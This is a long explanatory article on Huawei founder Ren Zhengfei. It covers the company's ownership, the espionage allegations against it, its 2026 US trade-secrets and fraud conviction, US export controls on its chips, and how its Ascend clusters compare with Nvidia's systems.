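# Ren Zhengfei on US sanctions, Chinese chips and artificial intelligence

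## Ren Zhengfei, Huawei and the American case against the company

Ren Zhengfei (born 1944) is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, smartphones and chips. The company is based in Shenzhen, employs about 208,000 people and operates in more than 170 countries, according to MyJoyOnline. Since 2019 the US government has restricted Huawei's access to American technology. In that time, Huawei's Ascend chips have become China's main alternative to the AI processors of Nvidia, the American market leader.

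Ren grew up in rural Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, as the eldest of seven children of two schoolteachers. His 2001 essay *My Father and Mother* describes years of hunger in which the family rationed every meal. He studied civil engineering in Chongqing and in 1974 joined the army's engineering corps, which sent him to the north-east to help build a synthetic-fibre plant. American critics often bring up his military service; Ren says he never held a rank. After the government disbanded the corps in 1983, he moved to Shenzhen and worked for an oil company's service arm. He founded Huawei in 1987 with 21,000 yuan, and at first the firm resold telephone switches from Hong Kong. Ren is now 82 and still chief executive, while the post of chair rotates every six months among a few senior colleagues.

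### Who owns Huawei

Huawei has never sold shares to the public. Its holding company has two registered shareholders, Ren with roughly 1 per cent and a trade union committee with the rest. Through that committee, well over 100,000 current and retired employees hold what Huawei calls virtual shares. The company decides who may buy these shares, which pay a dividend. Holders cannot sell them to outsiders, and most people who leave must sell them back. Holders vote for a commission of representatives, which elects the board. Ren can also veto some decisions, so he has more power than his 1 per cent stake suggests.

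Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, argued that Huawei's employees do not own the company in any ordinary sense. On their reading, a virtual share is a contract for a slice of the profits. The legal owner is the union committee, and Chinese unions answer to higher union bodies under the Communist Party. If Huawei's union works like other Chinese unions, they concluded, the company may count as effectively state-owned. Huawei replied that the union has no part in running the business and is only a legal vehicle, which it uses because Chinese law caps the number of shareholders a private company can register. Balding and Clarke established that employees lack ordinary title to the firm, but they did not show any official giving Huawei orders, and their conclusion about state ownership depends largely on the assumption that Huawei's union works like the others.

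### Spying and state control

US officials have accused Huawei of spying through the networks it builds, being controlled by the Chinese state, breaking American sanctions on Iran, and stealing trade secrets. Speeches in Washington often don't separate these accusations, but each needs a different kind of proof. Engineers can search a router for a backdoor, or hidden way in. State control depends on the law and on who can give orders to whom. For sanctions-breaking and theft, a jury can weigh invoices, emails and witness testimony.

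On 15 January 2019, six weeks after Canada arrested his daughter, Ren gave a rare round-table interview to foreign journalists. According to Huawei's transcript, he said that no Chinese law requires companies to install backdoors, and that neither he nor Huawei had ever received a government request for improper information. He said he would refuse such a request and would rather shut Huawei down than harm its customers for gain. He cited Apple as his model on privacy. A month later he told CBS News that Huawei would reject a demand for backdoors even if Chinese law required them.

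China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is hard to reconcile with that promise. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, which argued that the law does not authorise forcing equipment makers to plant backdoors. Clarke replied in a second paper of 2019 that the law's wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could refuse in practice, with no independent court to back it.

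Ren has compared Huawei with Apple, which in 2016 resisted an FBI demand in open court to help unlock a phone. No comparable case from China has come to light, and under Article 7 Huawei could not lawfully tell anyone that it had received a request. Outsiders therefore cannot check Ren's promise, even if he made it sincerely. The law shows that the Chinese state can make such requests, but not that it has made one to Huawei.

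Britain examined Huawei's equipment most closely. Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared engineers checked its code under the supervision of British intelligence. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, but said British officials did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The same year Finite State, an American security company, analysed nearly 10,000 firmware images (the software built into devices) from Huawei products and found at least one potential backdoor, such as a fixed password, in 55 per cent of them. A spy or a careless programmer might leave a fixed password in a router, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the code alone.

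American officials went further in February 2020, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could reach into mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers maintain for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no technical evidence. No public evidence refutes Ren's statement that Huawei installs no backdoors. But the statement is less reassuring than he suggests, because a supplier that maintains a network and sends it software updates can do harm later without a backdoor, and code with that many flaws gives any capable intelligence service a way in.

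### The New York case

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren's daughter, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. The next month the Justice Department announced two sets of charges. TechCentral reported that a 13-count indictment in Brooklyn accused Huawei, two affiliates and Meng of bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy over business in Iran. A separate case in Washington state alleged that Huawei stole trade secrets from the carrier T-Mobile and offered bonuses to employees who obtained rivals' technology. Fortune (2019) reported that the alleged T-Mobile thefts began in 2012.

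The Iran charges concerned Huawei's relationship with Skycom, a Hong Kong company. In the indictment, *U.S. v. Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd. et al* (2019), prosecutors alleged that Huawei ran Skycom as an unofficial subsidiary and used it to obtain American goods, technology and banking services that sanctions barred from Iran. Hiding the link, they alleged, allowed Huawei to claim ignorance of anything illegal that Skycom did. Judge Ann Donnelly later refused to dismiss most of the charges, citing more than $100 million in transfers through the US financial system, Techstrong.it reported. At that stage a judge takes the allegations as true. Prosecutors also alleged that Huawei's founder, whom they neither named nor charged, told FBI agents in 2007 that the company obeyed American export law and had not dealt directly with any Iranian company.

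Meng fought extradition for nearly three years. In September 2021 she signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and drop it if the defendant keeps to the terms. She pleaded not guilty but agreed, in a statement of facts, that what she had told the bank HSBC about Skycom was untrue. She then flew home, and China freed two Canadians it was holding. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) calls this a prisoner swap. The charges against her were dismissed in 2022.

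Huawei itself went on trial in September 2026, after prosecutors had added a racketeering charge and further allegations of theft. On 24 November, after an 11-week trial and four days of deliberation, the jury convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts. *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026) lists convictions for conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank and wire fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. The jury also convicted three subsidiaries, Huawei Device, Huawei Device USA and Futurewei (Telecompaper, *Huawei loses US criminal case over trade thefts and bank fraud*). No individual stood trial. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could run to billions of dollars.

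Some of the conduct was decades old. Prosecutors said that Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from a competitor, that a man working for it had slipped into a rival's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph circuits, and that an employee had removed a robotic arm from another company's lab to measure it. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, replied that prosecutors had presented a few people's wrongdoing as a grand conspiracy, that much of the allegedly stolen material was already public, and that Huawei had recalled the routers. The jury partly agreed with him, acquitting Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of the lead charge, racketeering conspiracy, which Heberlig described as an allegation that the company was corrupt from top to bottom.

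Huawei said that the racketeering acquittal confirmed those allegations had no factual basis, and that the other charges were "equally without legal or factual merit", according to Ganglani's *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (2026). Its lawyer expects to appeal. The company also said the trade-secret disputes were civil matters resolved long ago without any finding of wilful misappropriation, according to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026). In a separate civil case in 2019, however, a Texas jury found that Huawei had misappropriated technology from Cnex, a Silicon Valley storage start-up. The jury awarded no damages because it found that Huawei had not benefited, according to Evertiq's *Federal Court* (2019).

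The verdict covers the Iran business and the trade secrets. No count charged Huawei with spying through its equipment, and the jury did not have to decide whether Beijing controls the company. US Attorney Joseph Nocella nonetheless spoke afterwards of a "decades-long pattern of endangering U.S. national security", which goes beyond what the jurors decided. Huawei overreaches too, because prosecutors' failure to prove one sweeping charge beyond reasonable doubt does not weaken the ten they did prove. The verdict damages Ren's position on spying indirectly, because he is asking foreign governments to take the word of a company that a jury has now found defrauded its banks.

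### How the restrictions work

The export controls do not depend on the verdict, so a successful appeal would not lift them. The Commerce Department imposed the first of them by administrative order in 2019, citing the Iran indictment among its grounds.

Most firms that design such chips have them made by a **foundry**, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC is the leading one in China. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a **process node** and has a name in nanometres. A 7-nanometre process fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area than a 14-nanometre one, although the number no longer measures any part of the chip.

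Foundries print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. **EUV lithography** uses extreme-ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength can draw the finest lines in a single pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and it has never shipped one to China. A foundry without them can still reach fairly dense nodes by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but this adds steps and spoils more chips. AI processors also need **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, memory chips stacked beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

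In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. The requirement applied to goods from the United States and to foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeded a set share, usually 25 per cent. This cut Huawei off from many American components and from Google's apps on new phones, though the department continued to license some older items. The listing had little effect on the chips Huawei designed for itself, because TSMC made them in Taiwan and they contained little American content.

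The department closed that route in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Practically every advanced foundry uses American equipment, and from May 2020 a foundry needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs on it. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August the department widened the rule to cover any chip made with American tools if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei had lost access to the world's best chipmaking, and its main remaining option was SMIC, which was itself added to the Entity List in December.

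The controls of October 2022 applied to all of China. They barred sales of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions to fit under the limits, and the Commerce Department banned those a year later. In December 2025, however, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is better than the H100 but not Nvidia's best chip. The 2022 controls also barred Chinese factories making advanced chips from getting American equipment or help from American engineers. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023, and in December 2024 Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued a warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips have a reason to buy Ascend, but the limits on equipment and memory reduce the number that Huawei can have made.

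A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre, because the rules covered shipping a chip but not logging in to it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that serves companies with headquarters in China above a threshold of 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

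Accounts differ on when the rule began. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, says it took effect immediately, while Stan ties the start to publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, gives dates that fit Stan's account. It lists a start on 19 November and a deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing data centres to get a licence or cut off access.

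SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may now train their models at home and run them overseas, which would increase demand for Chinese chips. Ganglani notes that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, had already said in September 2026 that the company could not make enough chips for mainland China.

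## 2019 to 2024: from defiance to survival

*Huawei Founder Ren Zhengfei Breaks Silence as Global Pressures Mount* (Barrett, 2019) reports that Ren's round table in January 2019 was his first meeting with the foreign press in three years. By mid-June he had given at least 16 interviews and round tables, according to *5G and Huawei's fate* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He told Chinese journalists that his public relations department had pushed him into the interviews and was using him as a shield against bullets, since he was old and had little to worry about.

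Ren was at first friendly to Donald Trump, and praised his tax cuts in January 2019 (Elegant, 2019). In February he told the BBC there was no way the US could crush Huawei, because the world needed its more advanced technology (*Huawei's founder says world can't live without it*, 2019). Three months later the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and Ren had to explain how the company would manage without American parts.

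### Spare tyres

On 21 May 2019, less than a week after the listing, Ren took more than 40 questions from Chinese journalists. In Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (2019), his main claim was that the company had long been building "spare tyres", its own substitutes for parts it bought from others.

Ren traced the plan to a failed sale in the early 2000s, when Huawei agreed to sell itself to an American company for about $10 billion. The buyer's board then got a new chair and turned the deal down. Ren's younger executives refused to look for another buyer, so he told them they would one day meet the US at the summit and had better prepare. He did not foresee how severely the US would act against Huawei. In Huawei's *Sky News Interview mit Ren Zhengfei* (August 2019), he said he had expected a clash at the summit, but never one between a state and a single company.

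Ren said that in normal times half of Huawei's chips came from American firms and half from Huawei, although its own cost much less. He would keep buying American chips as long as Washington granted licences. One reporter, passing on a blogger's question, asked why Huawei didn't use its spare tyre before a blowout if the tyre was any good. Ren answered that using only its own chips would hurt Huawei's partners, and he wanted them to have healthy accounts. He was probably also thinking of the American suppliers who were asking their government for permission to keep selling to Huawei, since they would have had little reason to lobby for a customer that was about to drop them.

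Huawei's weak point was manufacturing. Ren said the company could manufacture all the high-end chips it needed, but it could only design them and relied on TSMC to make them. When a reporter from *Financial Weekly* asked whether Washington would put pressure on TSMC, Ren said not to worry, because it wasn't happening. That remained true for almost a year. In August 2020, with TSMC's last deliveries a month away, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, publicly regretted that the company had invested in designing chips but not in making them.

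Ren was less confident with Bloomberg on 24 May. He compared Huawei to a warplane full of holes that still had to fly home, an image he used all year. In the published excerpts, he said there might be backup plans for the engine and the fuel tank but perhaps none for the wings. He conceded that the ban would eat into Huawei's two-year lead in 5G, and he would not say how quickly the company could replace what it had lost. TechCentral reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough chips and other vital parts for at least three months. Ren invited his interviewers back in two or three years and asked them to bring a flower for the grave if the company had died.

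Ren's tone towards Trump had also changed. He still called Trump a great president, but now because banning sales to Huawei had given it free publicity. He found Trump's tweets laughable and said he might not answer if the president rang. Trump had suggested making Huawei part of a trade deal with China, but Ren said in August that he would rather go without sanctions relief if it required Chinese concessions, even if his daughter's legal fight in Canada took longer (South China Morning Post, *Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei doesn’t want relief from US sanctions*).

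Many Chinese consumers had begun to treat buying a Huawei phone as a test of patriotism. Ren told the Chinese journalists that his own children preferred Apple. He said Huawei's products were commodities and people should buy them if they liked them. When someone shouted about national pride at a staff rally, the company issued a notice discouraging such slogans. Ren called populism harmful to the country, and he told Bloomberg he would be the first to protest if Beijing retaliated against Apple.

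He had a commercial reason to say this, since a global company gains little abroad from being a nationalist symbol. Huawei still benefited from patriotism at home. Its 2019 annual report shows that revenue grew 36 per cent in China and less than 1 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Patriotism probably explains only part of that gap, because the loss of Google's apps hurt Huawei's phones abroad but not in China, where Google's services are unavailable.

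### The case for open trade

Ren based his wish to keep buying American products on an argument about how companies pay for technology, which he made at "A Coffee with Ren", a series of public conversations at Huawei's headquarters. The first, on 17 June 2019, included George Gilder, an American technology writer and investor, and Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab.

Ren said that in the industrial age a country could make its own sewing machines and tractors, but no country can make everything in information technology alone. In September he told Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* that a firm supplying a component to the whole world has to pay for the research only once. If the world split into blocs with their own suppliers, he argued, each bloc would have to repeat the research and each supplier would have a smaller market, so prices would rise without the components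 getting any better.

Ren thought the sanctions would hurt the US too. In the transcript of the June event (Huawei, 2019), he compared America to the upper reaches of a river. If water stops flowing down, the lower reaches dry up, and then the upper reaches do too, because their customers were downstream. Speaking to Friedman, he guessed that dominant American companies might keep only half of their world market share. He told *Fortune* that others would fill the markets they left, as grass grows better once someone lifts the stone off it.

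Huawei is good evidence for that last point. Cut off from Google's apps, it turned its HarmonyOS software into a phone operating system, and by 2024 it was launching a version separate from Google's Android. But Ren argued as if governments judged export controls by their cost, and a government that fears for its networks may knowingly accept higher prices. Friedman told him that America used to buy shirts and shoes from China, whereas Huawei's equipment goes into homes and streets, where buyers need a degree of trust that the two countries don't have. Ren replied that Huawei had no plans to sell equipment in the US, which didn't address the same concern in other countries.

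Ren's guests in June challenged him little. Gilder called the American policy suicidal, and Negroponte said it would be Huawei's Sputnik moment, a shock that makes a rival work harder. At the second event, on 26 September, the American computer scientist Jerry Kaplan made a more useful argument. He said that business needs predictability more than trust, and that technical safeguards, such as a second supplier, could protect a country's infrastructure without shutting Huawei out.

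In May, Ren told journalists that he supported the spirit of "independent innovation", an official slogan in China, but objected to innovating alone. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, had paid large royalties for other people's inventions. In September he said that if American firms could sell to Huawei again, it would buy from them even if that meant cutting production of its own components.

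### The offer to license 5G

In the Friedman interview on 9 September 2019, Ren said Huawei was ready to share its 5G technology with American companies. Friedman asked whether one of them could license all of it. Ren said yes, and told Friedman he was the first to hear it. Ren repeated the offer to *The Economist* the next day, and Hu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Huawei had confirmed Ren's remarks.

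Ren clarified the terms over the following fortnight. Huawei (2019) records him offering the patents, software source code, hardware designs, manufacturing techniques, and methods for planning and testing a network, plus chip designs if the buyer wanted them. The buyer would pay once and keep the rights permanently. At first he spoke of Western countries, but by late September he wanted a single American licensee, because Europe, Japan and South Korea already had their own 5G technology. That company could sell anywhere, including China.

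The offer was mainly a response to the spying charge. The buyer could rewrite the code until Huawei no longer knew what was in it. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government would then have even hypothetical control over networks built on the new company's equipment, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Economist Interview with Ren*. This would have safeguarded those networks, but not the ones in many countries that already ran on equipment Huawei had built and still maintained.

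Ren was open about his other motives. The fee would pay for research, and he wanted a rival strong enough to frighten his 190,000 employees, who he thought were growing lazy. He compared them to sheep that become stronger when wolves chase them.

Ren's interviewers had trouble believing his offer to license Huawei's 5G technology. Alan Murray, *Fortune*'s chief executive, told him that some people would call the idea crazy and question his sincerity. When *The Economist* asked for a rough price, Ren said he hadn't done any calculations. Its technology correspondent, Hal Hodson, asked whether American business and politics could turn the package into a global competitor, and Ren said he didn't think so. Asked whether the offer was just a nice gesture, he said yes, but added that Huawei would be serious if the US wanted to buy. Peter Cochrane, a former chief technology officer of British Telecom,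 also doubted that a licensee would overtake Huawei's own researchers, who were already working on what came after 5G.

The sale had practical problems too. Ren expected that neither government would need to approve it, which was hard to believe because Washington had just blacklisted Huawei and China restricts exports of some technologies. The buyer would also have inherited the code that British inspectors had criticised six months earlier.

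Ren told *Fortune* that many big American companies had been in touch, but he named none. No American company ever announced a deal, so nobody found out whether he meant the offer. In February 2020 William Barr, then US attorney general, suggested that the US and its allies consider taking a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's European rivals. American officials who wanted a 5G supplier evidently preferred one with no Chinese code in its products.

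### The forecast and the results

At the June event Ren also said that revenue would be about $30 billion below Huawei's forecast, at around $100 billion in both 2019 and 2020, and that growth might return in 2021. Reports often described this shortfall as a $30 billion loss over two years, and Converge Digest called it $30 billion of lost growth. Catherine Chen, a Huawei director sitting beside him, remarked that his numbers were not necessarily the same every time, and they did change. In May he had said the ban would not cause negative growth, and by September he put the loss at $10 billion.

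The table compares the June forecast with the revenue in Huawei's annual reports. The dollar figures use year-end exchange rates, so they do not always rise and fall with the yuan figures.

| Year | Ren's forecast, June 2019 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change in yuan | Revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 721 | +19.5% | 105 |
| 2019 | about $100 billion | 859 | +19.1% | 123 |
| 2020 | about $100 billion | 891 | +3.8% | 137 |
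| 2021 | growth "maybe" returns | 637 | −28.6% | 100 |
| 2022 | | 642 | +0.9% | 92 |
| 2023 | | 704 | +9.6% | 99 |
| 2024 | | 862 | +22.4% | 118 |
| 2025 | | about 880 | about +2% | about 126 |

Ren's forecasts for Huawei's revenue in 2019 and 2020 were too pessimistic. He expected a recovery in 2021, but revenue fell by more than a quarter that year.

The Entity List did less harm than Ren feared because TSMC could still supply Huawei. The company also hoarded parts, and the value of its inventories rose by almost three-quarters during 2019. Phone sales outside China did suffer. According to Converge Digest, Ren predicted in June that they would drop by 40 per cent, but in September he told *The Economist* that the decline was about 10 per cent, and customers in China more than made up for it.

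In March 2020 Ren still described the effect of the sanctions as "not much". But in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with South China Morning Post* (2020) he said that more than 20,000 staff had worked through the Spring Festival holiday because Washington might tighten the rules. He thought Huawei could survive without American technology but would lose its global lead if it did not develop its own within three to five years. He blamed the sanctions on a fairly small number of people. He admired the way Trump's impeachment had gone ahead while the president carried on working, and said Huawei should copy this kind of self-correcting system.

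US rules issued in May and August 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC, but it could go on selling phones from stock, so the table still shows healthy results for 2020. In 2021 the stock ran low. Revenue from consumer products halved, from 483 billion to 243 billion yuan, which accounted for more than nine-tenths of the fall in the company's total revenue. Sales to telecom carriers, whose equipment needs far fewer chips than a phone business does, fell by only 7 per cent. Part of the fall in consumer revenue came from losing the sales of a business that Huawei no longer owned.

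### Honor and the turn to software

Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, sold more than 70 million handsets a year. In November 2020 Huawei sold the brand to a consortium of over 30 dealers and distributors, along with a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Under new owners, Honor could buy chips that Huawei could not. The sale also helped to lift Huawei's profit by 76 per cent in 2021, its worst year for revenue.

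Ren's farewell speech to Honor's staff became public through the Xinsheng Community, Huawei's internal forum. He said Huawei was letting Honor go so that the sanctions would not drag down innocent employees, suppliers and shopkeepers. He compared the split to a divorce, after which neither side should cling to the other, and urged the staff to become Huawei's strongest competitor and beat it. He no longer believed, as he had in 2019, that Washington might be reasonable once it understood the company. Repeated rounds of sanctions, he said, had taught him that some American politicians wanted to kill Huawei rather than correct it.

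In February 2021 Ren told reporters in the northern city of Taiyuan that he would welcome a call from Joe Biden, who had just taken office. But he thought it extremely unlikely that the US would take Huawei off the Entity List.

That May, Reuters obtained an internal memo in which Ren told staff to concentrate on software, because the US had little control over it and Huawei could not make advanced hardware in the short term. He added that if Huawei came to dominate Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and Africa, and American standards did not match its own, the Americans would be unable to enter its territory. Ren was planning for the divided world he had warned against over coffee two years earlier. Because the memo was internal, he may have spoken more freely in it than he did to foreign journalists. He may also have concluded by then that the division had happened.

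In 2021 Huawei also set up industry teams that it called "legions". Normally a customer's problem passes from sales to product managers to researchers, who work in separate departments. A legion put all of them under one commander to serve one industry, an arrangement that Ren credited to Google. The first worked on coal mines. Others took on ports and customs, highways, solar power, and the energy supply of data centres, and by mid-2022 there were about 20. These industries needed sensors, networks and software more than the newest chips, so Huawei could sell to them with what it had. At a ceremony for the first five legions in October 2021, Ren told the staff that peace has to be fought for, and that they would fight for 30 years of peace so that nobody dared to bully them again.

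### Survival as policy

Ten months later, Ren was much gloomier. In a speech that circulated on the Xinsheng Community in August 2022, he predicted a painful decade for the world economy because of war, the pandemic and the American blockade. Survival would be Huawei's main aim until at least 2025. He told managers to pursue profit and cash instead of size, and to make sure that everyone felt the chill. Huawei would shrink or close marginal businesses and leave some countries.

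Revenue had already stopped falling by then, so the speech reads more as an instruction about spending than as a report on Huawei's accounts. Ren has always managed this way. He told Bloomberg in 2019 that his most famous slogan at the company was "survive, survive and survive".

In February 2023, Ren told a meeting of Chinese scientists that over three years Huawei had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a transcript of his remarks, but no outsider has checked the figures. They show little beyond the scale of the engineering effort, because a count of components treats a capacitor worth a few cents the same as a processor, and processors were the parts Huawei could not easily replace.

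Huawei's return to the premium phone market in August 2023, with a processor made in China, brought back growth. But on 14 October 2024, Ren told students at an international programming contest that Huawei still could not claim to have survived. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei*, he said that 99 per cent of Chinese companies could work with the US, had chips with more computing power than Huawei's, and could buy better things. He exaggerated their advantage, since American rules by then barred every Chinese company from Nvidia's best chips.

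Huawei's accounts did not look like those of a company in danger. *Huawei is ‘still struggling,’ says founder Ren Zhengfei* (Lim, 2024) reported revenue of $82.2 billion and profit of $8.8 billion for the first nine months of 2024, although profit was down almost 14 per cent. Ren's claim that the company was struggling was more convincing on chips. That autumn, the research firm TechInsights reported finding a TSMC-made processor inside one of Huawei's AI chips, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying the company. TSMC said it had cut off clients it accused of secretly passing chips to Huawei.

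## 2025 and 2026: making up for weaker chips

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of China's leading private companies in Beijing, and Ren was one of six who addressed him. The first official accounts reported little beyond Xi's remarks. The Chinese report by the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平在民营企业座谈会上强调*, lists Ren first among the speakers but does not quote him.

Four days later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, summarised the speeches. Ren told Xi that worries about China's "lack of core and soul" had eased, Goh reported for Reuters. The phrase goes back to a technology minister's complaint in 1999 that China had neither its own chips (the core) nor its own operating systems (the soul). *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Ren spoke of leading more than 2,000 companies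 that would together make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. The Reuters account does not mention that target.

A much gloomier version of the speech spread on Chinese social media the day after the meeting. In that version, according to Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025), Ren called the sector's successes superficial and the next five years a "window of life and death". Trivium warned that it could not verify the text. The gloomy tone fits Ren's remark to students four months earlier that Huawei could not yet claim to have survived, but a forger could have imitated it. The official version is not neutral either, because a Party newspaper chose which of Ren's words to print.

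### "One generation behind"

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Ascend chips could break American export controls. A foundry had probably made the chips with American technology and without the licence that the 2020 rule required, so anyone who used them might be in violation too. One Chinese data-centre company promptly halted a small order, and executives at ByteDance and Tencent worried about their business abroad. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, cites *The Information*, a technology news site, for these reactions.

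Schneider's article is an annotated translation of an interview with Ren that the *People's Daily* published on its front page on 10 June. Asked about the American warning, Ren said the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's single chips were still one generation behind. He said Huawei compensated by using mathematics to make up for physics, "non-Moore" methods to make up for Moore's law, and clusters to make up for single chips. Moore's law is the trend of chipmakers fitting about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Huawei cannot keep up with it without EUV machines, so it has to get more out of each chip with better algorithms, improve things other than transistor size, and link more chips together.

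Ren's estimate of the gap was fair, if slightly generous to Huawei. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, at about 754 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, a standard format for training. The figure for Nvidia's B200 was 2,250 trillion. The 910C had not quite caught up even with the previous-generation H100, at 989 trillion.

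Later in the same interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering gave results that matched the state of the art. Schneider asked what had happened to the earlier answer. Foreign coverage tended to focus on the later one, as in Lim's (2025) headline, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*. The two answers are compatible if Ren meant that Huawei's chips are individually weaker but a large enough system built from them is not.

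### Research and talent

Ren also said nobody could choke off China's software, because it consists of mathematics and code. He thought the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent. Huawei was spending about 180 billion yuan a year on research and development, and he said about 60 billion went to basic research with no performance targets. The other 120 billion went to products, whose results Huawei assessed.

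He justified the 60 billion by arguing that China pays for basic research either way, because foreign suppliers include their research costs in their prices. He gave the example of Luo Dengyi, an agricultural scientist who found in the 1940s that a wild fruit from Guizhou, Ren's home province, was very rich in vitamin C. Farmers there began to profit from the discovery only decades later.

Ren had been saying this since 2019, when he told Chinese journalists that China was used to solving problems with money, which works for roads and bridges, but that chips also needed mathematicians, physicists and chemists. He often cited Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish professor whose mathematical paper became a basis of Huawei's work on 5G. In 2019 the argument supported openness, since Huawei had found Arıkan's idea in the published literature. By 2025 Ren was using it mainly to explain how China could catch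 up with the US. A third is a very high share for a company to spend on basic research, and Ren may have been counting long-range engineering along with science.

### How clustering works

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among many. Each chip does its part of a calculation, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

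Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, has 72 chips in a single rack. The totals in the table are Blablová and Rahman's figures for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. The link speeds come from Epoch AI, the research institute that published their article.

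| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Ascend 910C | 72 B200 |
| 16-bit calculations per second, one chip | 754 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| 16-bit calculations per second, whole system | 290 quadrillion | 162 quadrillion |
| Rated power of the processors alone | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts |
| Data each chip can send per second | 400 gigabytes | 900 gigabytes |

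On paper, Huawei's system has 1.8 times the compute of Nvidia's, so Ren was right that clustering can compensate for weak chips. But Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips and nearly four times the power, before counting the network and cooling. Each calculation uses about twice as much electricity. China can probably supply that, and Ren counts its power supply among its advantages.

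The chips are a harder problem, because linking them does not create more. A cluster lets one customer train a bigger model, but a country with a million Ascend chips has the same total compute however it groups them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and that Nvidia sold 4.5 million of its own chips. If all of them had gone into systems like those in the table, Huawei's would have filled about 2,100 CloudMatrix machines, with as much compute as 3,700 Nvidia racks, while Nvidia's would have filled 62,500 racks.

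Huawei's newer systems are much larger. It planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips, in late 2026. In September 2026 it introduced the Atlas 960, according to AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Epoch AI says the Atlas 960 has 15,488 chips and expects it to ship in late 2027.

At that size, the chips can no longer all exchange data with one another at full speed, as they can in CloudMatrix. The 8,192 chips sit in racks of 64, with sixteen racks in each pod and eight pods in the system, so data going from one end to the other passes through shared links that may be congested. The design suits models made of many specialised parts, called experts, which send one another very small messages. Other work may run badly unless the software keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well these systems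 perform.

### Counting the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. The average Ascend chip is therefore equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip to almost 4. Huawei's total is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's because it makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the compute. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is 6 per cent.

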